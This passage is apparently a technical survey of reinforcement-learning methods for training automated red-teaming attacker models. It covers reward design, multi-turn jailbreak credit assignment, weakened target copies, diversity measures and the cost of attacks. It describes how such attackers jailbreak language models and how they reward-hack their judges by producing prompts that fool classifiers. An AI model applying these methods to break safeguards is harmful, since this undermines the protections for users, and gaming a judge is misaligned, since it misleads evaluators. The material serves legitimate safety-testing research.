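Perez and colleagues used an actor-critic algorithm. A second network, the critic, predicts the attacker's score, and the attacker learns from the difference between the predicted and actual scores. Later attackers are often trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model and usually has a critic too.

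Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics, does without the critic. The attacker writes a group of prompts for the same request, and the judge scores all the replies. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each individual score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether a prompt becomes more or less likely:

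$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, it scores 1 and the others score 0. The success gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so the update strongly favours the prompt that worked. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Only the drift penalty then affects the attacker, pulling it back towards the starting model. The same happens if all eight succeed.

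If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, about 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no successes. The attacker learns nothing from those groups, even though the target has responded to every prompt in them.

### Finding enough successes to learn from

*LLMStinger* (Jha, Arora and Ganesh, 2024) trains an attacker to write new suffixes similar to published ones. The attacker's prompt includes the harmful request and seven suffixes published by Zou and colleagues. Developers had already trained many models to resist those seven, but variations could still work.

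The judge returns only success or failure. When an attack fails, a second program compares the new suffix with ones that have worked before and scores it token by token, so the attacker can learn something even from a failed attempt. Jha and colleagues had to modify their PPO software to accept a separate reward for each token. Scoring suffixes this way also penalizes them for being unlike known attacks, including any that might have led to new kinds of attack.

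LLM Stinger succeeded on 89% of HarmBench test requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, while the best of 15 other methods reached 32%. On Claude 2 it reached 52%, against 2% for the next best. On GPT-4 Turbo it was about level with a version of TAP, at 81% to 82%. These figures are out of date because the target models are from 2023. Jha and colleagues counted a request as broken if either a suffix written for that request or any of 38 saved suffixes worked, so the figures are not single-attempt rates.

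*Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) searches for general attack strategies. One model writes a strategy, a second rewrites each harmful request to follow it, and only the first is trained. This search is harder than searching for suffixes because strategies have less in common with each other than variations on a suffix do, so one success is less useful for finding the next. Liu and colleagues also noticed that when nearly every reply is safe, training drifts towards satisfying the side conditions, such as not repeating a strategy, and away from making the attack succeed.

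Their main remedy is a weakened copy of the target, which they make by fine-tuning the target on harmful answers. The attacker tries each prompt on both models and receives

$$R = R_{\text{weakened}} + R_{\text{target}}.$$

The attacker's reward is 0 if both the target and a weakened copy of it resist, 1 if only the copy is jailbroken, and 2 if both are. Rewarding success on the copy is useful because prompts that fail on it almost always fail on the target too, so breaking the copy is a step towards breaking the target. But if fine-tuning has damaged the copy too badly, its failures have little to do with the target's. Liu and colleagues therefore make progressively weaker copies and stop before their behaviour becomes erratic. A sign of erratic behaviour is that prompts break one copy but not the weaker ones after it.

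Auto-RT also checks each prompt before sending it to the target. If the strategy repeats an old one or the rewritten prompt has strayed from the original request, Auto-RT ends the attempt there and applies a penalty.

The benefit varied widely between targets. On Gemma 2 2B, plain reinforcement learning reached a 6% success rate. Adding only the early check raised that to 7%, adding only the weakened copy raised it to 25%, and adding both raised it to 48%. On Llama 3 8B, plain reinforcement learning and Auto-RT both scored about 15%. On R2D2, a model with a defence aimed at this kind of attack, prompting for strategies with a few examples scored 27%, while Auto-RT scored 12%. All these figures average the 100 strategies that did best on the test requests, so they overstate what a typical strategy would achieve. Liu and colleagues treated two models with about 70 billion parameters as black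 boxes and put harmful examples in the prompt to imitate a weakened copy. Success rose from about 5% to 15%.

Many attackers start as chat models with safety training and refuse to write attacks, which can leave them with no reward to learn from. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker based on Llama-3.2-3B kept refusing throughout training and learned nothing. It trained steadily after being fine-tuned only on attacks it had written itself that contained no refusal. These attacks were not filtered for success, because the fine-tuning was only meant to make the model produce usable attempts during reward training.

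### Goals and judges the attacker has not seen

Researchers train most of these attackers with a judge that detects ordinary harmful content, then test them with a similar judge. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could pursue a goal it had never trained on, given only a description in words. Such an attacker would be useful to testers because new kinds of failure appear faster than anyone can build classifiers for them.

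The goals came from garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner for language models. For each goal, a large language model proposed specific examples, ways to disguise a request, and a rubric for recognizing success. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, received an example and a disguise and wrote an attack. A judge then applied the rubric to the target's reply, and GRPO updated the attacker. Letting the target judge its own replies generally worked better than using a separate eight-billion-parameter judge.

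Padmakumar and colleagues trained on 15 goals, most of them kinds of abusive language. They held back six others, all related to code, such as getting the target to write malware or to import software packages that don't exist. They scored these six with garak's detectors, which are mostly hand-written rules and were not used in training.

The attacker that did best in validation succeeded 85% of the time on new prompts for the training goals, up from 34% before training. Its success rate on the held-out goals rose only from 21% to 29%. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 38% on the held-out goals. So some of the skill carries over to new goals, but most of the improvement is specific to the training goals. For some held-out goals, success peaked early in training and then fell, which also looks like overfitting.

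The goals and the judges changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the smaller gain. A mistake in the pipeline also caused part of the shortfall. The model that prepared the prompts had altered some held-out goals so much that the attacker was pursuing something the detector didn't check for, so every version scored zero on those goals.

### Reward, episode length and algorithm

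It is hard to tell which of these many components matter, so Mohammedalamen and colleagues varied them one at a time in a simpler system. Their attacker is a small network rather than a language model. It chooses among five ways of rewriting a prompt, such as shortening or rephrasing it, and a separate language model carries out the rewrite. Each episode is a fixed number of rewrites, after which the attacker starts over.

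They compared a dense reward, which is the similarity between the target's reply and a reference answer, with a sparse one, which is 1 if that similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The success rates below are averages over five training runs.

| Target | Unmodified requests | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14% | 32% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 35% |
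| Qwen3-4B | 16% | 63% | 46% |
| Tiny Aya | 39% | 59% | 49% |

The best episode length also depended on the target model. Longer episodes helped against the Llama models, the shortest ones did best against Qwen, and length made little difference against Tiny Aya. PPO performed about as well as double deep Q-learning, a quite different method that estimates the value of each action. A bonus for reaching high similarity didn't help, and doubling the number of available rewrites made the attacker worse, presumably because it had more to explore with the same amount of training.

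The results of Mohammedalamen and colleagues support the claim that reward and episode length matter more than the algorithm does. Their own conclusion is stronger, that dense rewards and long episodes are the main drivers of success. But the best setting depended on the target, and where the two rewards differed most, the sparse reward did better.

They attribute the split to sparse rewards failing against targets that refuse a lot, because the attacker rarely sees a success. But Qwen resisted the unmodified requests about as well as the Llama models did, which doesn't fit that explanation. A further test supports it better. When separate safety classifiers screened both the prompts and the replies, successes became rarer, and the dense reward did better than the sparse one in every combination. All the targets were small open models, and a language model that writes its own attacks might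 respond differently to the same changes.

### Credit across a conversation

An attacker can also spread its attack over several messages. Perez and colleagues found that when they prompted their attacker to keep provoking the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. Training a multi-turn attacker adds the problem of credit assignment, which means estimating how much each of the attacker's messages contributed to a harmful reply at the end of the conversation.

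One option is to reward each message for the harmfulness of the reply it gets. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *TROJail* that this is short-sighted, because a harmless opening message earns no reward even if the rest of the attack depends on it.

SEMA's attacker avoids the problem by writing all its messages in advance, without seeing any replies. The whole script is then a single output, and GRPO gives it a single score based on the target's last reply:

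$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{alignment} \times (\text{risk} + \text{detail}).$$

Each part lies between 0 and 1. Alignment measures whether the reply still addresses the original request. Because the other parts are multiplied by it, a dangerous and detailed answer to a different question gets no reward. The scheme leaves the attacker fewer possibilities to explore, but the attacker can't adapt if the target reacts unexpectedly.

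Feng and colleagues also ran one of the more direct comparisons between training by reward and training by imitation. On HarmBench, which they had not used for training, SEMA succeeded on 75% of requests with a single attempt, averaged over two small open models and GPT-4.1-mini. A version that learned by supervised fine-tuning reached 25%, and one that learned from pairs of better and worse attacks reached 27%.

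TROJail's attacker sees the target's replies. Its main reward is the harmfulness of the final reply, and every message the attacker sends in the conversation shares that reward. Xiong and colleagues add two rewards for individual messages. One is the harmfulness of the immediate reply, set to zero if the target refuses, which discourages the attacker from asking for too much too soon. The other is for replies that resemble the original request in meaning, and it counts for more later in the conversation.

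Against Gemma 2 9B, the final-reply reward alone gave a success rate of 65% with three attempts, and adding both message-level rewards raised it to 78%. The harmfulness reward accounted for most of the gain. The average improvement across four targets was smaller, from 81% to 86%, and on Qwen2.5-7B the message-level rewards made almost no difference. This fits the pattern in Auto-RT, where intermediate signals help most when the final signal is scarce. Even without the message-level rewards, the 81% average was well above the 67% for the best earlier method that optimized each message separately.

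Sharing one score across a conversation still misplaces some credit. If the judge scores every reply and the second one is already harmful, a pointless third message gets credit for a success that came before it. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, fix this by counting only what happens from a given message onwards. For conversation i and turn t, with rewards r and T turns in all, they compute

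$$R_{i,t} = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,t} = \frac{R_{i,t} - \mathrm{mean}_j(R_{j,t})}{\mathrm{std}_j(R_{j,t})}.$$

The method compares each message with the messages at the same turn in the group's other conversations. A message can earn credit for a later success but not for an earlier one. A variant normalizes the immediate and future rewards separately before adding them.

With up to three attempts per request, the two versions had average success rates of 98.3% and 97.9% across four targets and three benchmarks, compared with 86.6% for SEMA and 86.2% for TROJail. The two versions barely differ, so the benefit seems to come from scoring turns separately rather than from the exact weighting. Comparing messages within a group is still imprecise because the conversations have diverged by the third turn, and a mediocre message may score well because it followed a good one.

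### Learning to fool the judge

The attacker learns to raise the judge's score, which is only a proxy for harm. A prompt that the judge mistakenly scores as a success can therefore earn as much reward as a real jailbreak. Learning to produce such prompts is called judge exploitation, a form of reward hacking.

The effect on reported results is easy to write down. Suppose that a share a of the target's replies are truly harmful, and that the judge correctly flags a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. Then

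$$\text{reported ASR} = c\,a + f\,(1-a).$$

Training raises the reported rate, and it can do so by raising either a or f. An error rate measured on other attacks may therefore be far too low for an attacker trained against the same judge.

Feng and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case by replacing SEMA's reward with a check for refusal phrases. The attacker learned to ask harmless questions. The target never refused, so the attack always worked by that measure, but a language-model judge found no successes. In a milder version, they removed only the alignment part of the reward. The target then refused less often, which on its own would suggest that the attacker had improved, but the success rate according to the language-model judge fell from 67.5% to 50.4%.

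Trained classifiers make mistakes too. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), which adds a reward for novelty, lists a polite reply from Llama-2 on whether a cat can be a friend. The toxicity classifier gave the reply a 0.987 probability of being toxic. The paper reports that none of its human participants could get a reply that scored above 0.5, and presents this as evidence of how strong automated red-teaming is. But some of the attacker model's advantage over people may come from finding the classifier's mistakes, which people trying to provoke real toxicity would have no reason to look for.

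Rule-based detectors are even easier to satisfy. In early experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers on one goal at a time, with a garak detector as the reward, and saw simpler attacks and more reward hacking. The detector for malware only checks whether the reply contains code. One reported success is a basic network-monitoring script, which the target supplied with a warning to get permission before using it. They found little reward hacking after switching to many goals, each with its own rubric, perhaps because no single trick satisfies all the rubrics.

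The risk is greatest when the same judge provides the training reward and scores the final results. LLM Stinger used the HarmBench classifier for both. Jha and colleagues say they checked the target's outputs by hand to rule out gaming, but they don't report how often they disagreed with the classifier. In Mohammedalamen and colleagues' study, the similarity score used as the reward is also the main part of the success measure. GASP's success rate on Llama-3 was half as high under an independent judge, which gives some idea of how large the inflation can be.

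Scoring the same attacks with several judges is a simple precaution. Against GPT-oss-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, SEMA's success rate on AdvBench was 63% by absence of refusal, 58% by the HarmBench classifier and 36% by a language-model judge. ActorAttack, a multi-turn method that involves no training, scored 88%, 19% and 7% on the same measures. It beats SEMA on absence of refusal, the crudest measure, but does much worse on the other two, mostly because its conversations drift to harmless subjects.

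If the judge fails to recognize some kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and stops doing so, and the final report omits the problem. Perez and colleagues considered such misses worse than false alarms, which a person can weed out afterwards. They suggested lowering the classifier's threshold and treating whatever it flags as candidates for review.

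## Keeping attacks varied

Attacker models trained only to succeed tend to repeat a few tactics, a problem researchers call mode collapse. For example, Perez and colleagues' attacker kept generating questions about being invisible. This repetition makes an attacker less useful for testing because its attacks expose fewer weaknesses for developers to fix.

### Why the best attacker repeats itself

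Suppose an attacker has two tactics, one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time. If it uses the first with probability a, its expected success rate is

$$0.6a + 0.5(1-a) = 0.5 + 0.1a,$$

which is highest when a = 1. The optimal attacker never uses the second tactic, even though it works almost as well. A developer who trains the target on these attacks may block the first tactic without ever hearing of the second, which still works half the time. Nor would a tie help. If both tactics succeeded 60% of the time, every mixture would score the same, and one tactic could disappear by chance without lowering the reward.

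The drift penalty from the previous section changes this result. If the starting model uses both tactics equally often, the best attacker under the penalty uses them in the ratio

$$\frac{q^{*}(\text{first})}{q^{*}(\text{second})} = e^{(0.6-0.5)/\beta}.$$

The attacker uses the second tactic 27% of the time with β at 0.1, but only about once in 22,000 attacks with β at 0.01. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a penalty of this kind leaves every option with some probability, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. But a tester who samples a few hundred attacks would almost certainly miss a tactic that comes up once in 22,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seems to describe the problem better. It says that maximizing expected reward causes the collapse and the penalty only opposes it, so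 the penalty needs careful tuning.

Real attackers lose variety more gradually than the example suggests. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker three times with GRPO, rewarding only success, while also updating the defender. To measure variety, Tava turned each attack into an embedding, a vector that represents a text's meaning, and averaged the distances between attacks on the same request. By the final check, this average was 37% to 39% below the untrained attacker's, and the success rate on the first attempt had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

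In two of the three runs, the spread rose by more than 40% before it fell. The tactics also shifted toward presenting the request as fiction or a hypothetical, which accounted for 14% of successes early in training and 63% at the end. However, one run finished with 79% of its successes in that family of tactics, while in another, most successes were still divided among four families.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) looked for the cause by comparing an attacker trained against a changing defender with one trained against a frozen defender. After 12 updates, the attacker facing the changing defender had kept 89% of its original spread, compared with only 50% for the other. Updating the defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. Attacks that resembled the previous round's successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than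 those that resembled its failures, so rewarding success favours attacks similar to those that have already worked. This fits the two-tactic example, but Tava ran each condition only once and did not test a different reward.

### Paying for novelty

The most direct remedy is to reward the attacker for writing something new. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* adds three terms to the usual objective:

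$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y) - \lambda_E \log q_\theta(s) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(s) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(s)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\theta \,\|\, q_0).$$

The term with λ_E rewards randomness. The two B terms reward a prompt for differing from everything the attacker has written so far in training, one by comparing word sequences and the other by comparing embeddings. In the two-tactic example, the bonus for the first tactic shrinks each time the attacker repeats it. Once that bonus is more than 0.1 below the bonus for the second tactic, the second tactic has the higher total reward.

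Against GPT-2 and two instruction-following models, the method produced more varied attacks than plain reinforcement learning, and at least as many succeeded. Simpler remedies did worse. A stronger drift penalty increased variety but made the attacks less effective. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, helped only somewhat, and the reward for randomness did little by itself. According to the paper, this is because randomness doesn't depend on what the attacker has already tried.

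When successes are rare, novelty rewards can dominate training. Liu and colleagues noticed the same problem with side conditions such as not repeating a strategy. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried the novelty-reward method on Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which have more safety training, and it found no successful prompts. According to the curiosity paper, the right reward weights may depend on the model and the task.

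Padmakumar and colleagues tried adding a diversity term to their general-purpose attacker. In one configuration, the term made successful attacks more varied and raised success on held-out goals, but slightly lowered success on the training goals. In the configuration that had worked best without the term, training collapsed when they added it, and they could not explain why.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

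Another approach is to stop looking for the single best attack. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee and colleagues used this method to train an attacker that writes harmful prompts from scratch. If J(s,y) is the probability a classifier gives to the target's reply y being harmful, the attacker aims for the distribution

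$$q^{*}(s) \propto W(s) = q_0(s)^{1/\gamma}\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log J(s,y)\big]\Big).$$

The first factor favours natural text and the second favours harmful replies. The constants γ and β set how strongly each counts. Suppose our two tactics are equally natural and always score 0.6 and 0.5. With β at 1, the attacker should use them 55% and 45% of the time. With β at 0.1, the split is 86% to 14%, and as β approaches zero, the attacker again uses only the first. Sampling in proportion to reward therefore keeps attacks varied only if β is large enough.

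In theory this differs little from reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, whose optimum is also a weighted version of the starting distribution. Lee and colleagues note that, for text, GFlowNets are equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness. The practical difference comes from the loss:

$$\big(\log Z + \log q_\theta(s) - \log W(s)\big)^2,$$

where Z is a learned constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the attacker writes a prompt more often than its weight W justifies, this loss makes the prompt less likely, even if it succeeds. The loss also applies to any prompt, including old ones kept in a store. An attacker can therefore continue to learn from a tactic it has almost stopped using, whereas the reinforcement learning in the previous section mostly learns from the attacker's latest attempts.

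The balance was still hard to get right. On Gemma-2B, only 12% of the GFlowNet attacker's prompts succeeded. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected the high-scoring prompts from the first stage and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them, giving each prompt equal weight. This raised the success rate to 85% and made the result less sensitive to β. A follow-up, *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026), also combines imitation with a GFlowNet, using supervised fine-tuning to teach the attacker the basic form of an attack.

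An attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded 98% of the time on the same target by writing almost the same prompt every time. That prompt never worked on nine of ten other open models. The two-stage attacker scored lower on the original target, but its attacks were much more varied and worked on all ten other models, with success rates from 23% to 77%.

Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERA*, start from a question of probability: given that the target produced a harmful reply, which prompts are likely to have caused it? By Bayes' rule,

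$$P(s \mid \text{harm}) \propto P(\text{harm} \mid s)\, q_0(s).$$

For the two tactics, this gives the 55% to 45% split directly. VERA trains an attacker to approximate the distribution by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q_\theta}\big[\log P(\text{harm} \mid s) + \log q_0(s) - \log q_\theta(s)\big],$$

with a judge's score in place of the unknown probability of harm. The last term makes a prompt worth less as the attacker concentrates on it, which discourages collapse.

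In practice, VERA stops training at the first successful jailbreak, because Lochab and colleagues found that the attacker degenerated if training continued. The finished attacker may therefore be far from the distribution in the theory. VERA also trains a separate attacker for each harmful request, so one round of training can produce many attacks on that request but must be repeated for the next. Its prompts for 50 requests to Vicuna-7B shared fewer word sequences than those of two methods that start from human-written templates, but those methods are fairly easy to beat on this measure because the templates themselves make prompts look alike.

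### Choosing the goals first

An attacker can vary what it asks for or how it asks. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) handle the two separately in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. A language model first lists many goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging whether the target's reply achieved it. The attacker then learns to pursue whichever goal it receives.

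Their attacker makes several attempts at each goal, and sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked. From the second attempt on, it earns a reward for using a different style. If φ(s) is the embedding of attack s, and P is a projection onto the directions in which the goals' own embeddings vary, the style part and the reward are

$$\phi_{\text{style}}(s) = \phi(s) - P\phi(s), \qquad R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(s_t), \phi_{\text{style}}(s_T)\big).$$

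Removing the goal directions stops the attacker from getting this reward just by changing the subject. Taking the maximum compares each new attack with the most similar earlier one. Beutel and colleagues multiply this reward by the one for success, so a novel attack that fails gets little reward. They also penalize length, because the attacker had learned to look varied by adding arbitrary text.

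The attacking models were about the size of GPT-3.5, and their target was GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives averages over ten attempts per goal, and over three training runs for the trained attackers. A higher style score means more variety.

| Attacker | Jailbreak success | Jailbreak style variety | Injection success | Injection style variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.67 | 2% | 0.78 |
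| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.05 | – | – |
| Novelty reward | 69% | 0.21 | – | – |
| Generated goals, one attempt per goal in training | 89% | 0.31 | 32% | 0.56 |
| Several attempts, overall difference rewarded | 86% | 0.38 | 42% | 0.50 |
| Several attempts, style difference rewarded | 79% | 0.48 | 35% | 0.62 |

On jailbreaks, the full method's attacks were almost ten times as varied by this measure as those from plain reinforcement learning, but their success rate was 17 percentage points lower. The comparison with the attacker trained with the novelty reward is less certain, because that attacker's success rate varied greatly between runs.

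The jailbreak success rates also overstate how often the attacks achieved their assigned goals, because they count any reply that a moderation classifier flagged. The single-attempt attacker achieved its goal 15% of the time, and the multi-attempt attackers did so 3% of the time. The attackers had mostly learned to get replies flagged while ignoring their instructions, so the attacks lacked much of the variety in the generated goals.

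The prompt-injection experiment is a better test of goal generation because the goal's own question was the only measure of success. No general classifier could judge success, since a reply that is right for one user may be the result of an injection for another. The attackers trained on injections placed in web pages, and the team tested them on injections placed in the results of software calls. Success was lower than for jailbreaks, but all the trained attackers stayed fairly varied. The differences between them were small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest benefit of training on several attempts was that later attacks on the same goal became more varied, which did not happen with the single-attempt attacker.

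### Making old attacks stop working

A developer can change the target instead of the attacker's reward, either by training the attacker against many defenders or by repairing a single defender as the attacker finds its weaknesses. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. In the two-tactic example, once the target has learned to refuse the first tactic, the second becomes the better choice even for an attacker that only maximizes success.

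The attacker trains with the GFlowNet objective for a fixed period, and every prompt that works goes into a shared collection. The target then trains to refuse those prompts. The attacker goes back to its original weights and loses its store of past attempts, so it doesn't waste the next round on tactics that no longer work. After several rounds, a final attacker learns to imitate the whole collection. The variety of attacks rose over the first five rounds and then levelled off.

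Yun and colleagues compared Active Attacks with an ordinary GFlowNet attacker by training a separate target to refuse each attacker's prompts, then attacking each target with the other attacker's prompts. Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against the target trained on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the target trained on Active Attacks prompts. The paper presents this as a relative gain of more than 400 times, but the ratio is that large mainly because 0.07% is close to zero. The 31% rate is more informative because it means that training on the ordinary attacker's prompts left many weaknesses open.

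Both attackers made the same number of queries for reward. The extra safety training added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or roughly 6%, to a run of about 22.5 hours. Rounds of safety training also improved attackers based on REINFORCE and on the novelty reward. The targets in the main experiments were small open models with at most seven billion parameters. The attackers wrote their own harmful questions instead of trying to get the target to comply with a given request that it would otherwise refuse.

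These results may differ from Tava's, where updating the defender only delayed narrowing, because Tava used weaker measures. Its attacker kept its weights from one round to the next, and each defender update used at most 64 successful attacks. It is unclear whether resetting the attacker or training the target on everything found so far matters more.

### Variety before success

In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) change the order of training so that the attacker learns a wide range of tactics before it specializes. It first learns from about 2,000 jailbreaks chosen for their variety, each with a written plan. In the second stage, it earns rewards for attacks that keep to the request and differ from the others in their group, but the target's reply doesn't yet affect the reward.

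Success enters only in the third stage. Like Auto-RT, Jailbreak-R1 uses weakened copies of the target to make successes less rare, but it introduces them one at a time, from the weakest to the strongest. The reward is

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} 1 + R_{\text{div}}(s) & \text{if the attack succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

so an attacker can't make up for failure by being original.

Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 65% of HarmBench requests, averaged over eight models from 2023 to 2025, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. Its diversity scores were between 0.96 and 0.99. A version without the first stage reached 56%, with diversity between 0.84 and 0.88. Training generally raised success and lowered diversity from one stage to the next, so the later rewards seem to have preserved some of the initial variety without adding much. The diversity scores call for some caution because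 Guo and colleagues calculated them from the same two kinds of similarity, in wording and in meaning, that they had used as a reward.

### Measuring variety

All these comparisons depend on how researchers measure variety, and the common measures have serious weaknesses. Self-BLEU counts the short word sequences that a prompt shares with the others, so an attacker can improve its score by rewording a single tactic. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) still uses Self-BLEU as its main diversity score, to match earlier work.

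Embedding distance can stay low under some rewording, but it also depends on subject matter. Two prompts about different crimes can be far apart even if they use the same trick, so the score can rise while the tactics stay the same. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) criticizes the measure for this reason. Yun and colleagues found that earlier attackers scored well on embedding distance while concentrating on a few categories of harm. When Beutel and colleagues read the attacks from their novelty-reward baseline, they found them "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite seemingly high scores.

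Length also affects how varied attacks appear. In Tava's first study, short attacks differed from one another more than long ones did, even before training, and the trained attackers wrote longer attacks. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss of variety shrank from 37–39% to 28–32%, so length explained some of the apparent loss but not most of it.

The alternative is to sort attacks into categories and count. Yun and colleagues give each pair of prompts a distance of 1 if they fall into different harm categories and 0 if they fall into the same one. The average is essentially the Gini–Simpson index,

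$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where p_k is the share of attacks in category k. An attacker that uses only one of our two tactics scores 0, and one that splits them 55% to 45% scores 0.495.

The result depends on what the categories describe. An attacker that applies one tactic to many kinds of harm looks varied if the categories are harms but repetitive if they are tactics. *ASPIRE* (2026), which tests for prompt injection, therefore calculates the index separately for the consequence, the method and the place where the injected text appears. Categories can also miss anything their designer didn't think of. Tava's labels assign each attack to the nearest of seven known families, so a new tactic that resembles an old one would not be counted as new.

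Neither approach accounts for whether the attacks work. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2, the novelty-reward attacker had an average embedding distance of 0.85 and no successes, while the GFlowNet attacker with its second stage had a distance of 0.68 and succeeded 63% of the time. On variety alone, the novelty-reward attacker scores higher, and random text would probably score higher still.

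The curiosity paper avoids this by measuring variety only among successful attacks, but its result then depends on the classifier that judges success. The paper counts 196 successful prompts against Llama-2, but if many of them resemble the harmless question about a cat, their variety only shows that the classifier can be fooled in many ways.

Yun and colleagues' cross-attack test compares attackers without having to define similarity. If a target trained on one attacker's prompts can still be jailbroken by another's, the second attacker has found a weakness that the first missed. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test, and only the target trained on their two-stage attacker's prompts resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers well. The test still needs a reliable judge, and it can only compare attackers that someone has trained, so it won't reveal a weakness that both attackers miss.

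## What training an attacker does to the cost of attacks

Published speed-ups for trained attackers, such as AdvPrompter's, often leave out training time. Whether training saves time overall depends on how many attacks someone makes with the model and which method they would have used instead.

### The break-even point

Let C_train be the cost of training an attacker, c_sample the cost of writing and testing one prompt with it, and k the number of prompts it tries per request. Let C_opt be the cost of optimizing an attack on one request from scratch. For N requests, the trained attacker costs C_train + N·k·c_sample and the search costs N·C_opt. The two are equal at

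$$N^{*} = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{C_{\text{opt}} - k\,c_{\text{sample}}}.$$

Training is cheaper for more than N* requests. If k samples cost as much as a search, training never pays.

Suppose, using invented figures, that training takes 200 GPU-hours, a search takes 1 GPU-hour per request, and 100 samples from the trained attacker take 0.01 GPU-hours. Then N* is 200/(1 − 0.01), or about 202 requests.

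The break-even point for training an attacker depends heavily on which attack it replaces. Training AdvPrompter took about 32 GPU-hours, and GCG needs about 1.8 GPU-hours per request, so AdvPrompter breaks even with GCG after about 18 requests. But PAIR took only 34 seconds per request against Vicuna. Even if all of that were GPU time and AdvPrompter's samples took no GPU time, AdvPrompter would need nearly 3,400 requests to break even with PAIR. These are rough estimates, since the experiments used different targets and PAIR's attacker ran on someone else's hardware.

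Training an attacker to imitate search results takes more compute at minimum, because the searches have to be run first. Liao and Sun ran GCG on 445 requests to make AmpleGCG's training data, so AmpleGCG can't use less total compute than GCG until it has attacked at least that many further requests.

The formula also assumes that both methods succeed equally often. If the trained attacker breaks a share a_train of requests and the search breaks a_opt, the cost per broken request is equal at

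$$N^{*} = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{(a_{\text{train}}/a_{\text{opt}})\,C_{\text{opt}} - k\,c_{\text{sample}}}.$$

With the same invented costs, an attacker that succeeds half as often as the search breaks even at about 408 requests instead of 202.

Developers also replace their models and update their safeguards, and either change may make a trained attacker useless. If the attacker has to be trained from scratch for each of four versions of a target, the break-even point rises fourfold, to about 808 requests. If each retraining costs a quarter as much as the first training run, it rises only to about 354. Search has no training cost, although the attacks it has found may stop working too. A developer who tests a new safeguard every week on a few dozen requests might therefore never recover the cost of training, while someone who needs thousands of fresh attacks on one model would recover it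 quickly.

This assumes that the person using the attacker also paid to train it. Once someone releases a trained attacker, C_train is zero for everyone else, and the attacker is cheaper than search from the first request.

### What more tries can do

Cheap samples are only useful if more of them lead to more successes. As with the diffusion attacks, k independent tries at a request, each with chance p of success, break it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. That chance differs between requests, so ASR@k is an average over all of them:

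$$\text{ASR@}k = 1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big].$$

The way the chances are spread over the requests matters a great deal, as four invented cases show.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every request | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% on half the requests, zero on the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 20% on half, zero on the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 10% on half, 1% on the rest | 5.5% | 37% | 82% |

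The first two attackers have the same success rate on a single try. With more tries, the second falls behind because it can't break half of the requests, so its success rate never exceeds 50%.

The last two rows show two ways training could improve the second attacker. The first doubles its chance of success on requests it can already break, which doubles its single-try rate but makes no difference after 100 tries. The second gives it a 1% chance on the other requests, which barely changes the single-try rate but raises the 100-try rate from 50% to 82%. Comparing single-try rates would therefore favour the wrong attacker for anyone who can make 100 tries. This is another reason to want varied attacks, since a new tactic may work on requests that the old ones never break.

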